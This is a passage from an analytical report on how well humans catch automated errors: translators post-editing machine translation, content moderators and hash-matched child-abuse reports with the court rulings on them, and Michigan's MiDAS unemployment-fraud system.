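Yamada's explanation is that the old system made mistakes a person would not make. It left words untranslated and got the syntax wrong, which readers notice at once. The neural system made a similar mix of mistakes to the students' own translations, most often mistranslations. In one sentence, Apple's Gil Amelio "turned to NeXT Computer", meaning that he looked to the company for an operating system. The machine translated this as Amelio moving to NeXT. The sentence sounded natural, and most students left the error in. The passage accounted for 38% of all the errors that students failed to correct. Elsewhere,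 the machine had Jobs becoming "a member" of *Toy Story* instead of being credited as executive producer. Students tended to see that something was wrong, but some wrongly changed it to say that Jobs had invested money.

Students may have read just as carefully despite the lower catch rate. The same two sentences had been among the hardest in 2014, when many easier errors raised the average. When a system stops making obvious mistakes, only the difficult ones remain, so the catch rate will fall even if reviewers are just as diligent. An agency that plants errors to test its translators should therefore update those errors when it changes translation systems.

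The experiment was small, with one text and only ten major errors in the second translation, and Yamada concludes that the difference in correction rates was not significant. But one of Minder and colleagues' results is consistent with that difference. DeepL produced the best drafts of the three systems, yet Systran's drafts scored higher after editing, 89.7 against 84.5. About 10% of Systran's errors concerned content, compared with roughly a quarter of DeepL's. The rest were errors of language and terminology, which editors may find easier to see.

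The international standard for post-editing, ISO 18587, requires post-editors to understand the common errors that translation systems make. Yamada doubts that anyone can keep this knowledge current, because the errors change with each new kind of system.

A second reader can help, but may work on the same sentences as the first. *Translation Quality and Effort Prediction in Professional Machine Translation Post-Editing* (Vardaro, Schaeffer and Hansen-Schirra, 2019) analyses English–German translations at the European Commission, where a reviser checks the post-editor's version. If the post-editor had corrected a mistranslation, a term or a point of style, the reviser was likely to correct the same type of error in the same sentence. Presumably the post-editor had often seen the problem without solving it, as Yamada's students did with *Toy Story*. To study how much effort each kind of error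 takes, the researchers then tracked the eye movements of 30 of the Commission's language professionals as they edited 100 sentences.

Both of those studies predate translation by large language models, whose output is usually more fluent. Translators may still edit it heavily. *Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Implementation Impacts in Social and Health Care* followed an in-house team post-editing such translations at a Finnish public health and social care authority. The team left only 11% of 1,261 Swedish segments and 16% of 112 English ones unchanged, and altered about half of the words. On the same measure, Minder's translator group altered around a tenth or less, depending on the system.

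The Finnish translators clearly did not approve everything unchanged. But according to the study, an edited word was not necessarily wrong, and the count does not distinguish a corrected dosage from a preferred synonym. It also leaves out the errors that the translators missed.

### Highlighting suspicious words

If editors' main problem is noticing errors, software that highlights doubtful words might help. Sarti and colleagues tested this with 42 professional translators. Twenty-four of them did the main editing, half from English into Italian and half into Dutch, and the others prepared the highlights or judged the results. The texts were 8,744 words of biomedical abstracts and social media posts, translated by NLLB, an openly available model.

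The researchers divided the editors among four versions of the task, with three people per version in each language. One version had no highlights. Another highlighted words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed, which is about as good as highlighting can get. In the other two, software chose the highlights. One marked words about which the translation model had been uncertain, and the other used XCOMET, a separate model trained on errors that people had labelled.

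They also planted 13 critical errors in each language, such as a wrong number, a missing negation or a garbled acronym. The table shows how many of these the editors fixed. It also shows the major errors that other translators later found in a sample of the finished text.

| Version | Planted errors fixed | Major errors left, Italian | Major errors left, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation before editing | – | 55 | 39 |
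| No highlights | 44% | 19 | 24 |
| Highlights from earlier translators | 63% | 6 | 32 |
| Highlights from the model's uncertainty | 60% | 42 | 18 |
| Highlights from XCOMET | 60% | 28 | 30 |

Professionals working without highlights missed more than half of the planted errors, even though they were correcting texts full of mistakes and had good reason to stay alert. In one case the researchers reversed the meaning by removing a negation, and only 10 of the 24 editors across all four versions corrected it. None of the six editors without highlights fixed any of three errors in acronyms.

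Highlights raised the share of planted errors that editors fixed by 16 to 19 percentage points. That is a worthwhile gain if it is real, but the test had only 13 planted errors and six editors per version. However, in three of the four comparisons between software highlights and no highlights, editors with highlights left more major errors in the text. Each group had only three editors, so the difference may be due to who was in each group. Overall quality scores differed little between the versions.

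Editors can also leave an error uncorrected after the software has marked it. The highlights based on the model's uncertainty covered all 13 planted errors in both languages, but editors fixed only 60% of those errors. These highlights covered between 16% and 20% of the text, and editors changed only about a quarter of the highlighted characters in Italian and a fifth in Dutch. Some editors said they disregarded the highlights, and one called them "more of an eye distraction".

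There is little sign that automation bias led editors to trust unmarked words too much. XCOMET left three of the planted errors unmarked in both languages. On one of these, an added phrase, editors using XCOMET did worse than those without highlights, but they did better on the other two.

No version of the highlights made editors consistently faster. Two thirds of the editors who had used highlights worked more slowly with them on biomedical abstracts than they did on similar texts without them, some taking twice as long. The same proportion were faster on social media posts, by up to three times. Sarti and colleagues think that a highlight in a medical text prompts the translator to check a term, whereas one in a social media post often points to a style problem that is quick to fix. If so, the extra time spent on medical texts may be worthwhile.

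With highlights, Italian editors changed more of the text and Dutch editors changed less. The Italian editors changed 5% without highlights and 12% to 16% with them, while the Dutch editors changed 14% without highlights and 9% to 11% with them. Sarti and colleagues suggest that culture may play a part. Since only three people in each language worked without highlights, individual habits seem at least as likely an explanation.

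Most editors said afterwards that the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, but their results on the planted errors suggest that the highlights did help.

Newer tools also explain the errors they flag. In the tool described in *TranslationCorrect* (2025), the editor can hover over a highlighted phrase to read GPT-4o's explanation of the suspected error. According to the tool's human study, these explanations go deeper than XCOMET's highlights alone. But as with the rationales at MIT Solve, a persuasive explanation of an error that isn't there could lead a translator to make a good sentence worse.

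### The American rule on medical translation

US law sometimes requires a review of machine translation. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act (2010) prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The National Health Law Program's *Title VI and Section 1557 Language Access Requirements* (2025) explains that covered organisations must take reasonable steps to give people with limited English meaningful access to their services.

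Under a rule that the Department of Health and Human Services issued in 2024, a machine translation "must be reviewed by a qualified human translator" if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language, according to eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*. Most medical instructions would seem to meet at least one of these conditions. Holland & Knight's *OCR Shores Up Access to Healthcare with Nondiscrimination Protections* (2024) notes that there may be exceptions in urgent circumstances, and that an employee who merely claims to be proficient in a language does not satisfy the law.

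The requirement for a human translator was still in the federal code on 20 July 2026. In October 2025, a federal court had struck out parts of the 2024 rule, but only where they extended protection to gender identity, and the other provisions remain in force (Federal Register, 2026). On 23 July, HHS (2026) announced a separate change to its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which ended liability for "disparate impact", meaning policies that disadvantage one group more than others without intent to discriminate. This does not alter the requirement for a human translator, but it may weaken the legal pressure on hospitals to provide translations at all.

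Like the EU rules on human oversight, this rule sets no minimum for review time or for the share of errors reviewers must catch. It also doesn't require anyone with medical training to look at the text.

How much a reviewer has to catch depends heavily on the language. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* compared unreviewed AI translations of the instructions patients take home from hospital with professional ones. Translators who did not know which was which scored 148 sections in each of four languages. The table gives the share of sections with an error that could affect the patient's care. The last column, calculated from those figures, shows the share of faulty AI sections a reviewer would have to correct, without introducing errors elsewhere, to match the professional translations.

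| Language | AI | Professional | Catch rate needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 62% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 67% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 86% |

The professionals in QE4PE fixed 44% of planted critical errors without highlights, and Minder's translator group corrected 54% of the machine's errors. If medical translators did no better, reviewed AI translations into Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali would be worse than ordinary professional ones, though catch rates from Italian, Dutch and French may not apply to these languages. A Somali translator who finds an error in nearly every section would probably discard the draft and start again, which is safe but saves no time. Chinese and Vietnamese drafts may be riskier, because about half of the sections are fine and the translator has less reason to distrust the rest.

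In Spanish, machine translation was already about as good as professional translation by this measure. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026) reports that Spanish-speaking physicians and medical interpreters judged the language model Claude Sonnet's translations of 100 sets of instructions to be accurate. The case for dropping review in Spanish is still not strong. In the comparison study, 24% of the AI translations and 12% of the professional ones contained a serious error when counted by whole sets of instructions instead of sections. With only 34 sets, that difference could be due to chance, but a study that small could easily miss a real difference.

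The rule treats all these languages alike. A hospital with few translators would prevent more harm by sending them the Somali and Chinese texts first, but a reviewer still has to approve a technical text in Spanish. The rule also requires language services to be timely, and a patient who leaves the emergency department before a translator is free may go home with instructions in English.

Most of this medical research uses translators or doctors to judge the machine, so it reveals little about how well they review. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, for example, had medical translators rate the output of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate in Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese. *Fluent but not fail-safe* comes closer to the review that the rule describes, because experts corrected DeepL's English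 translations of German radiology reports. But it used the experts' corrected versions as the benchmark, so any error they overlooked was treated as correct.

Someone outside the hospital could check whether the review works. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, already assesses whether they comply with Section 1557, and *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* proposes extending those assessments to AI-assisted translation. An assessor could use the method from QE4PE, removing a "not" from a few sets of instructions before they reach the translator, and keep any that come back uncorrected from reaching patients.

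## Moderators deciding on material flagged by software

A translator can check the machine's draft against the whole source text, but a content moderator deciding whether a post, picture or video breaks a platform's rules often has little more than the item itself. The deciding fact, such as why somebody took a photo, may be in records the moderator can't see.

### How an item reaches a moderator

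Some detection software recognises files that a person has already judged. It converts each upload into a hash, a string of characters that identifies the file, and checks it against a list of hashes of known illegal files. The strictest kind of hash changes whenever the file does, so two files with the same hash are identical. Looser kinds still match after small edits. In *United States v. Johnson* (2026), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., Judge Pan explains that Google's tool for videos flags an upload if any part of it matches a known video.

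Hash matching can't find new material, so platforms also use classifiers, models trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely an item is to break a rule. Google developed one in 2018 to recognise abuse images that nobody had seen before, according to The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022). Such images may lead police to children they don't yet know about. Platforms typically let software act alone when a classifier's score is very high and send less certain items to moderators. The moderator either clears the item or picks the rule it breaks. If it breaks a rule, the platform removes the post or suspends the account, and the user can appeal.

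The AI's output here is the flag. If the flagged item doesn't break the rules, the flag is wrong, and the moderator corrects the error by clearing the item. A moderator who clears an item that did break the rules overturns a correct flag. Moderators reviewing the queue can't catch what the software failed to flag unless a user reports it.

A person has often reviewed a known file long before software flags a copy of it. A Google employee or contractor views a file once, classifies it, and adds its hash to the company's database. When another user uploads a matching file, Google sometimes has a person confirm the match and sometimes reports the file automatically. If a suspicious file has no match, an employee looks at it, according to Newsom's opinion in *United States v. Brillhart* (2026), from the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Yahoo's policy in the same case was to have a person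 check every file before reporting it.

Reusing a decision this way saves a lot of work, but it also repeats mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly adds a popular image to the list, everyone who shares that image gets flagged. A second opinion is therefore more useful when the hash is added than at any later match. Analysts at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of child abuse material, look at a file at least three times before adding it to the list they share. By the end of 2025, that list had 12.1 million hashes and 78 companies were using it, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

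### Minutes per decision

In 2020 Paul Barrett of New York University counted about 15,000 people moderating Facebook and Instagram, most of whom worked for contractors, and about three million flagged items a day. That averages 200 items a day for each moderator, or less than two and a half minutes per item. The real workload could be lower because software settled some items, or higher because moderators took days off. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook's review teams made the wrong call in more than one case in ten, depending on the type of content.

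Both figures are old. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, now requires the largest platforms to publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language and how they train them. This helps to show whether anyone can read a flagged post in Maltese, but not how long they spend on it.

Moderators mostly apply the platform's own rules. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions in the EU enforced terms and conditions, according to the European Commission's *Two years Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions*. Much of this work resembles applying a written rule, the part of the emissions task that checkers did worst. Moderators can see the item, and the difficulty is deciding how the policy applies to it.

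### Complaints and how often they succeed

Article 20 of the DSA gives users at least six months to complain to an online platform about a moderation decision. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and the platform may not decide them "solely on the basis of automated means". Like the GDPR, which has similar wording, the article does not specify how much the person has to do, and it sets no minimum time per complaint.

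Users appealed 165 million decisions in roughly the Act's first two years. To have a person spend one minute on each, platforms would need about 850 full-time staff for complaints alone, or about 8,500 at ten minutes each, assuming seven working hours a day and 230 days a year. Companies of this size could afford either, but one minute is not long enough to research the background of a disputed post.

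Platforms reversed 30% of those 165 million decisions, or about 50 million. The rate may be rising. Maynard's personal blog post *DSA appeals do they work* uses the platforms' own data to calculate that the largest platforms reversed their original decision in 39.1% of the complaints they ruled on between July and December 2025. That figure excludes Google Search, which logged 17.8 million complaints and disclosed no outcomes for them.

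Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, whose decision the platform doesn't have to follow. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, and accepts complaints about material left up as well as material taken down (*Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*, 2026). From April 2025 to March 2026, it reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them (Euronews, 2026).

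| Who reconsidered | Decisions | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms, since the DSA took effect | 165 million that users appealed | 30% |
| Largest platforms, second half of 2025 | Complaints they decided | 39.1% |
| Independent bodies | Disputes they resolved | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, year to March 2026 | 1,400 reported posts left up | 70% |

It would be a mistake to conclude that platforms get a third or more of their decisions wrong. Most people never appeal, and those who do are not a random sample. Call the reversal rate r, and suppose a user is k times as likely to complain about a wrong decision as about a right one. If the people handling complaints never make a mistake, the share of all decisions that were wrong is

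r / (r + k × (1 − r)).

If 30% of appeals succeed, the error rate across all removals depends on who appeals. It is 30% if wrongly treated users are as likely to appeal as other users, about 8% if they are five times as likely, and about 2% if they are 20 times as likely. Users with a good case have more reason to appeal, but spammers may routinely appeal every removal, while someone who loses one harmless comment may not bother. If wrongly treated users are only half as likely to appeal, the error rate is about 46%.

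The people handling complaints make mistakes, and a reviewer who granted three complaints in ten at random, without reading any, would produce the same 30%. The figure also combines decisions that software made alone with those in which a moderator approved a bad flag, and only the second kind bears on the moderators' catch rate.

Figures from outside bodies come from an even narrower selection of cases. Appeals Centre Europe received about 24,000 disputes in a year, compared with roughly 80 million appeals to the platforms themselves. More than three quarters of the decisions in its first report overturned the platform, but these included default rulings in cases where the platform never sent the content, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. The result on hate speech is still worrying, because it concerns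 posts that users had already reported to the platform.

Platforms must publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation separately from the reversal rate, according to the European Commission's *DSA brings transparency*. This contradicts Maynard's description of the reversal rate as the closest thing the DSA provides to a "self-graded error rate". The published error rate is only as reliable as the judgments the platform checks its software against. If a platform counts a removal as wrong only when the user complains and wins, the error rate has all the flaws of the reversal rate.

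A platform that wanted a better estimate of its moderation error rate could draw a random sample of items, including some that the software never flagged, and have experienced people judge them without seeing the original decision. To measure how often moderators catch the software's mistakes, it could add innocent items with false flags to their queue. Neither method depends on which users complain.

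### A father's photos

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom The New York Times identifies only as Mark, noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen and took photos to track the problem. A nurse asked the family to send pictures before a video consultation. Mark's phone backed the photos up to Google, whose classifier flagged them. Mark lost access to his account two days after taking the photos.

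Google requires a moderator to confirm that a flagged photo meets the legal definition of child sexual abuse material before the company reports it. Claire Lilley, Google's head of child safety operations, told the Times that the reviewers had not detected a rash or redness. So people did look at the photos, and the absence of visible signs of illness seems to have counted against Mark. Google had consulted paediatricians so that its reviewers would know which conditions might appear in medical photos.

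After the flag, Google searched the rest of the account and found a video from six months earlier of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember it but thought it probably showed a family morning he had wanted to record. The digital rights group EFF says employees went through his entire collection of family photos.

Police served warrants for everything in the account, including searches, messages and location history. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred". He had tried to reach Mark but couldn't, because Google had shut down Mark's phone service and email along with the rest of his account.

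Google rejected Mark's first appeal within days without giving a reason. He appealed again with the police report, and Google refused again. The software flagged a Houston father's photos the day after Mark's troubles began. A detective quickly cleared him after seeing his messages with the paediatrician, but he didn't get his account back either. Google told the Times that it stood by both decisions.

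The Times reporter saw Mark's photos and thought the flag was understandable, since they were explicit and only the context made them innocent. That is also a fair defence of the moderator, who might not have been able to tell from the picture alone, even with a longer look. In Houston, a conversation with a doctor settled the matter.

Google's rejection of the appeals is much harder to defend. Google had Mark's explanation by then, and later had the findings of an investigator who had searched his account. It may have regarded the video as a separate reason to refuse. It may also have refused because restoring an abuser's account would be a scandal, while refusing an innocent customer would do the company very little harm. If so, a more careful reviewer would not have helped, because Google had no reason to want the error found.

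Two cases can't establish how often such errors happen, but they show how statistics can hide them. The clearinghouse said that in 2021 it had alerted authorities to "over 4,260 potential new child victims", and the Times reports that the count included both boys.

Software can also flag a file correctly but lead to the wrong conclusion about its owner. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes an app developer who uploaded a widely used research dataset to Google Drive without knowing that it contained abuse images. Google suspended his accounts. He reported the dataset to a child safety organisation, which eventually led to its removal, but he was locked out for months. A moderator who checked only whether the images were illegal would have been right to confirm the flag, but would not have learned that he had uploaded them unknowingly.

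### Why it matters in law whether anyone looked

American companies that discover suspected child abuse material must report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline, although no law requires them to search for it. NCMEC passes the reports to police. In most settings described so far, a reviewer who clicks without reading adds nothing, but here a reviewer who opens the file can change what the police are allowed to do next.

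The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before they search something private, but it doesn't bind private companies. If a private party has already opened something, police may examine it without a warrant, as long as they learn nothing significant beyond what the private search revealed. In the leading case, from 1984, employees of a delivery company opened a damaged package, found white powder, and then called a federal agent. Courts now have to decide whether Google has "opened" a photo that only its software has processed.

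In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that a Google employee who had looked at someone else's copy of an image had not searched Wilson's copy, even if the two were exact duplicates. Google's software had matched four of Wilson's email attachments with images that employees had classified earlier. Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened the attachments. A San Diego police officer did, without a warrant, and then described them in applications to search Wilson's email and home. The court held that the officer was the first person to intrude on Wilson's files and had learned something new and critical by opening them. It threw out the conviction.

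In July 2026, Judge Newsom's court reached the opposite result from the Ninth Circuit in *Brillhart*. An employee had once viewed an image and judged it illegal, and the matching hash showed that Brillhart's file was the same image, so the officer who opened it learned nothing materially new. Two other federal appeals courts also accept exact matches, and two more side with the Ninth Circuit, so the appeals courts are split three to three. Police in Florida can therefore open such a file without a warrant, while police in California need one.

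Three weeks later, Pan avoided the question in *Johnson* by deciding the case on other grounds. Google had sent 19 reports containing about 220 files that nobody at the company had viewed. Because Google's video tool also matches altered videos, it was unclear whether any of the files were exact copies. The court knew of no ruling that an inexact match is enough.

Wisconsin's highest court held in January 2026 that police had not needed a warrant for a video that nobody at Snapchat or NCMEC had viewed, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026). NCMEC had matched the video to visually similar files. The defendant asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, and its docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026) lists the petition on the justices' agenda for 28 September.

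These cases depend mainly on whether a person viewed the file, and much less on how carefully they viewed it. A tired moderator who opens a video for two seconds and clicks "confirm" may help the police's legal position as much as one who studies it. The reasoning of the exact-match courts does depend on the original reviewer having been right, since a match with a wrongly classified file would misinform the officer about what the file shows.

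But when a classifier flags a new image, no employee has ever seen it, so police have no earlier viewing to rely on unless a moderator looks at the image before the company reports it.

### Reports that nobody checked

When police do need a warrant, getting one can take days or weeks, and evidence may disappear in the meantime. The Decoder's *AI-generated child abuse reports delay investigations*, summarising reporting by The Guardian, adds that automated reports often lack the details an officer needs to get a warrant. It also says police can open an unreviewed report only with a warrant, which overstates the rule because courts have split on this. But an officer who is unsure of the law may well apply for one to be safe. In Johnson's case, a prosecutor told the detective to do so, and the magistrate refused to sign the warrant because he thought it unnecessary.

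Amazon is an extreme example of how many false positives unreviewed reports can contain. In 2025 its AI division sent the CyberTipline about 1.1 million reports of possible abuse material in data for training AI models. After human review, Amazon determined that 99.6% were false positives and confirmed 4,376, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. These false positives made up about 5% of the 21.3 million reports NCMEC received that year. None of Amazon's reports contained usable information about an offender or victim.

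Amazon could have discovered how common false positives were without reviewing a million files. If someone had opened 100 of the flagged files at random, most likely none would have been correctly flagged. The company has since added filters to reduce false positives, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire* (2026).

NCMEC's complaints about other companies are more about missing information than false alarms. In a letter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), NCMEC wrote that companies boast about how many reports they send but "fail to disclose that millions of reports lack basic information". The dating app Grindr sent 111,334 reports in 2025, and only 4% included a location, down from 35% a year earlier (The Washington Times, 2026). Moderators can't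 supply this information by examining a picture more carefully, so the company has to collect it and attach it to the report.

Meta responded to the criticism by saying that it had launched or advanced more than 100 technical improvements to its reporting since May 2024, and that NCMEC had failed to acknowledge them in its letter. According to the Senate committee, TikTok has significantly reduced its reports of irrelevant content.

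A company deciding whether to have people check its reports has conflicting incentives. The law requires it to report what it discovers, so sending a doubtful file is the cautious choice. In states where courts accept exact hash matches, a human check adds little to the police's legal position. But Perkins Coie's *Can Providers Be Sued for Mistaken CSAM Reports* describes a federal court ruling, *Lawshe*, that gives companies a reason to check. If a company reports an "unconfirmed" match from a database hosted by NCMEC without checking it, and the image turns out to be legal, the person it reported may be able to sue.

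### How much to leave to software

The platforms' best argument for more automation is that much of the human work is repetitive. Companies sent NCMEC 55.7 million images and videos in 2025, and about 62% of them were copies of others sent that year. Hash matching spares NCMEC's staff from viewing the same abuse again. Moderators' health is another reason to automate. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators who said the work had caused post-traumatic stress and other conditions.

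Reviewers also need to reach urgent reports quickly. NCMEC escalated about 53,000 reports in 2025, roughly one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. People tend to miss what they rarely find, and working through reports in order could leave a child in danger for longer. Software that sorts the queue can help even if it is too unreliable to make the decision.

The number of reports is a weaker reason to send them unread than it first appears. If companies had a person spend five minutes on each of the 21.2 million reports they sent in 2025, they would need about 1,100 full-time staff, by the same assumptions as before, shared among just over 300 companies. They would need more staff to review the flags they ended up clearing as well, and fewer if they skipped exact copies. Money is a smaller obstacle than the question of whether it is right to have 1,100 people watch this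 material all day, when somebody has already judged many of the files.

That suggests people should mainly review new material. When a file exactly matches one that three analysts have confirmed, a moderator can add little about the image, though somebody may still need to ask how it got into the account. A classifier's flag on a new photo is a guess, and a wrong guess can lead police to search somebody's whole digital life. A company that can't afford to check every such flag can at least check a random sample before sending a million of them.

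If software makes more of the first decisions, a person will look at those decisions only when someone complains. The EU's complaint rule then matters much more, but it helps only people who complain. It probably wouldn't have helped Mark even if he had lived in Europe and the Act had been in force, because Article 20 covers online platforms, which spread users' material to the public, and his photos were in private storage.

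## Investigators reviewing benefit-fraud findings made by a computer

In Michigan, state employees who reviewed computer-generated accusations of benefit fraud often applied the same rules as the computer, so even a careful employee could confirm a false accusation.

In October 2013, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, began looking for fraud by people who had claimed unemployment benefits. It followed fixed if-then rules rather than learning from data as current AI does. *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five former claimants, describes the rules in detail.

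A contractor had recommended automation partly to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud" because they thought it too punitive. That reluctance may have protected innocent people, but it may also have been expensive. Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the state auditor thought the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency had also failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years.

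### From a mismatch to a fraud finding

Under Michigan law, an overpayment is fraud only if the claimant caused it by intentionally misrepresenting or concealing something important. MiDAS could compare records, but it couldn't establish intent.

Employers report each worker's wages by quarter (13 weeks), while claimants report to the agency every two weeks. MiDAS flagged a case when someone received both wages and benefits in the same quarter. The agency then asked the employer for a weekly breakdown. If the employer didn't provide one, the program divided the quarter's wages equally among the 13 weeks.

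Suppose someone earns $1,300 a week for the first seven weeks of a quarter, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other six. The program would average the $9,100 in wages over all 13 weeks and show earnings of $700 in each week for which the person had truthfully reported no work. The same could happen to almost anyone who lost a job partway through a quarter.

One of the plaintiffs had supposedly earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. (That plaintiff later admitted fraud in a court settlement while bankrupt, so the suspiciously even wages don't prove that the accusation was false.)

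After flagging a case, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. It asked whether they had intentionally given false information, and why they believed they were entitled to benefits, with eight answers to choose from. Three answers to the second question led to a finding of fraud even if the claimant had denied any intent: "I needed the money" and two saying that someone else had filed or certified the claim.

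Claimants had 10 days to answer the questionnaire online or 14 days on paper, and the program treated failure to reply as proof of intentional fraud. But many people had little chance of seeing the questionnaire. MiDAS reviewed six years of past claims, so some recipients had long since stopped receiving benefits. The emails told them to check their accounts without mentioning fraud, and the program kept sending letters to addresses even after earlier letters had been returned. The US Department of Labor reviewed a set of fraud findings and found that most had been made automatically against people who had not returned the questionnaire.

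A claimant found guilty had to repay the benefits and pay a penalty of two to four times that amount, with interest of 1% a month. The penalty was four times the overpayment if the overpayment was $500 or more. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. If they neither appealed nor paid, the state could take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

One plaintiff who had not returned the questionnaire received a bill for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties. Somebody had visited the plaintiff's online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding, and the plaintiff admitted regularly deleting the agency's emails. Still, ignoring a questionnaire is poor evidence that someone lied on an earlier form. The agency overturned the finding in 2017.

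### What the state reversed

Claimants sued in April 2015, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency turned off automatic fraud findings that August, then reviewed the old cases. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for 62,784 cases in which the claimant had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed.

The program alone had decided 40,195 of these cases, and the agency reversed 85% of them, or about 34,200. The program had started the other 22,589 cases and then referred them to an investigator. The agency reversed 44% of those, or about 9,900. Overall, it reversed about 70% of the fraud findings it reviewed.

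Press accounts often give the system's error rate as 93%. That figure comes from a partial review in 2016, in which the agency examined 22,427 findings made by the program alone. Michigan Public's *State review* correctly described it as a result for some of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged, but later accounts, including Carr's, apply it to the whole system. If all 22,427 cases are among the 40,195 in the final review, the agency must have reversed about 75% of the rest to reach 85% overall. The early rate may have been higher because the first batch contained more findings based solely on a failure to respond, all of which examiners overturned.

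### Whether the investigators helped

Findings that an investigator had reviewed were about half as likely to be reversed as those no investigator had reviewed. The investigators may have stopped many false accusations, but the agency did not assign cases to them at random. If the program referred cases in which claimants had replied, and decided the unanswered ones itself, the investigators' cases may have contained better evidence from the start.

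The review also covered only cases that ended in a penalty, so the 22,589 cases exclude anyone an investigator cleared. The 44% is therefore the share of confirmed findings that the state later withdrew, and it can't be used to calculate what share of the program's mistakes investigators caught.

The published figures are consistent with investigators catching most of the false accusations or none of them. Suppose 85% of the accusations they received were wrong, the same share as for the program's own findings, and they never cleared anyone who was guilty. Then they must have caught about 86% of the false accusations, because only 44% of the findings they confirmed were wrong. But they would also have had to clear about 62,000 cases to end up with 22,589 confirmed ones. The agency's announcements about the review don't mention clearing anywhere near that many, though doing so would have been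 a good defence. Alternatively, 44% of the accusations may have been wrong when investigators received them, and the investigators may have caught none.

It isn't clear which cases a person had examined. In the federal litigation, the agency estimated that only about 14.8% of the findings may have been made automatically. In May 2017 it said the computer had decided more than 20,000 of roughly 50,000 cases, and in August it put the number at 40,195 of 62,784.

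Part of the confusion is that MiDAS handled a case in stages, and either an employee or the program could complete almost any of them. The record showed an employee's name beside a stage, or "batch" if the program had completed it. In one plaintiff's case, an employee typed in some old questionnaire answers and opened the investigation. The record shows that about four hours later, the program changed the case's status from awaiting a decision to closed. Another employee nevertheless swore that they had decided it. A name in this record, like a claims handler's click on "approve", was weak evidence that anyone had weighed the facts. If the agency counted cases like this as reviewed, the investigators who did examine their files may have done better than the 44% suggests.

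The agency said that in most reversals, claimants had received benefits they weren't due but had not intended to commit fraud. A fraud finding raised the amount owed on a $1,000 overpayment from $1,000 to $5,000 before interest.

### When the reviewer follows the same faulty rule

The best evidence of what investigators missed is an interim count from May 2017, in the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). By then the agency had re-examined 14,454 cases that had involved staff in some way and reversed 6,872 of them. The table gives the reasons, with approximate numbers calculated from the published percentages.

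| Reason for reversing the finding | Share of reversals | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Finding rested on wages averaged over a quarter | 72% | 4,950 |
| Agency reached the claimant and learned something new | 15% | 1,030 |
| Information had arrived after the original decision | 7.5% | 515 |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% | 340 |
| Appeals system had sent the case back | 0.5% | 30 |

At the time of the original findings, the agency accepted averaged wages as evidence that someone had worked in a particular week. An investigator could check the division by 13, compare the result with the claimant's reports and find that everything agreed with the accusation. Neither more time nor training in the agency's rules would have helped. To catch the error, the investigator had to see that an average can't show when someone worked, and needed the authority to reject a finding that the rules supported.

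According to the federal district court, staff could decide fraud cases "based on the same logic trees" as the program. One claimant's questionnaire went to an address where the claimant probably no longer lived. The claimant then called the agency and gave a new address, a homeless shelter. Nobody resent the form, and 17 days after the call the agency issued a fraud finding. An examiner later swore that they had decided the case on the available information, with a manager's approval. A manager's approval adds little protection if both the examiner and the manager accept that an unanswered form proves fraud. The claimant won on appeal more than two years later.

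Without the reversals for averaged wages, the agency would have reversed about 13% of the staff-involved cases in the interim count. That is probably closer to the share of mistakes that careful work under the existing rules could have prevented. Some claimants whom the agency reached in 2017 would presumably have given the same information to an investigator who phoned them in 2014.

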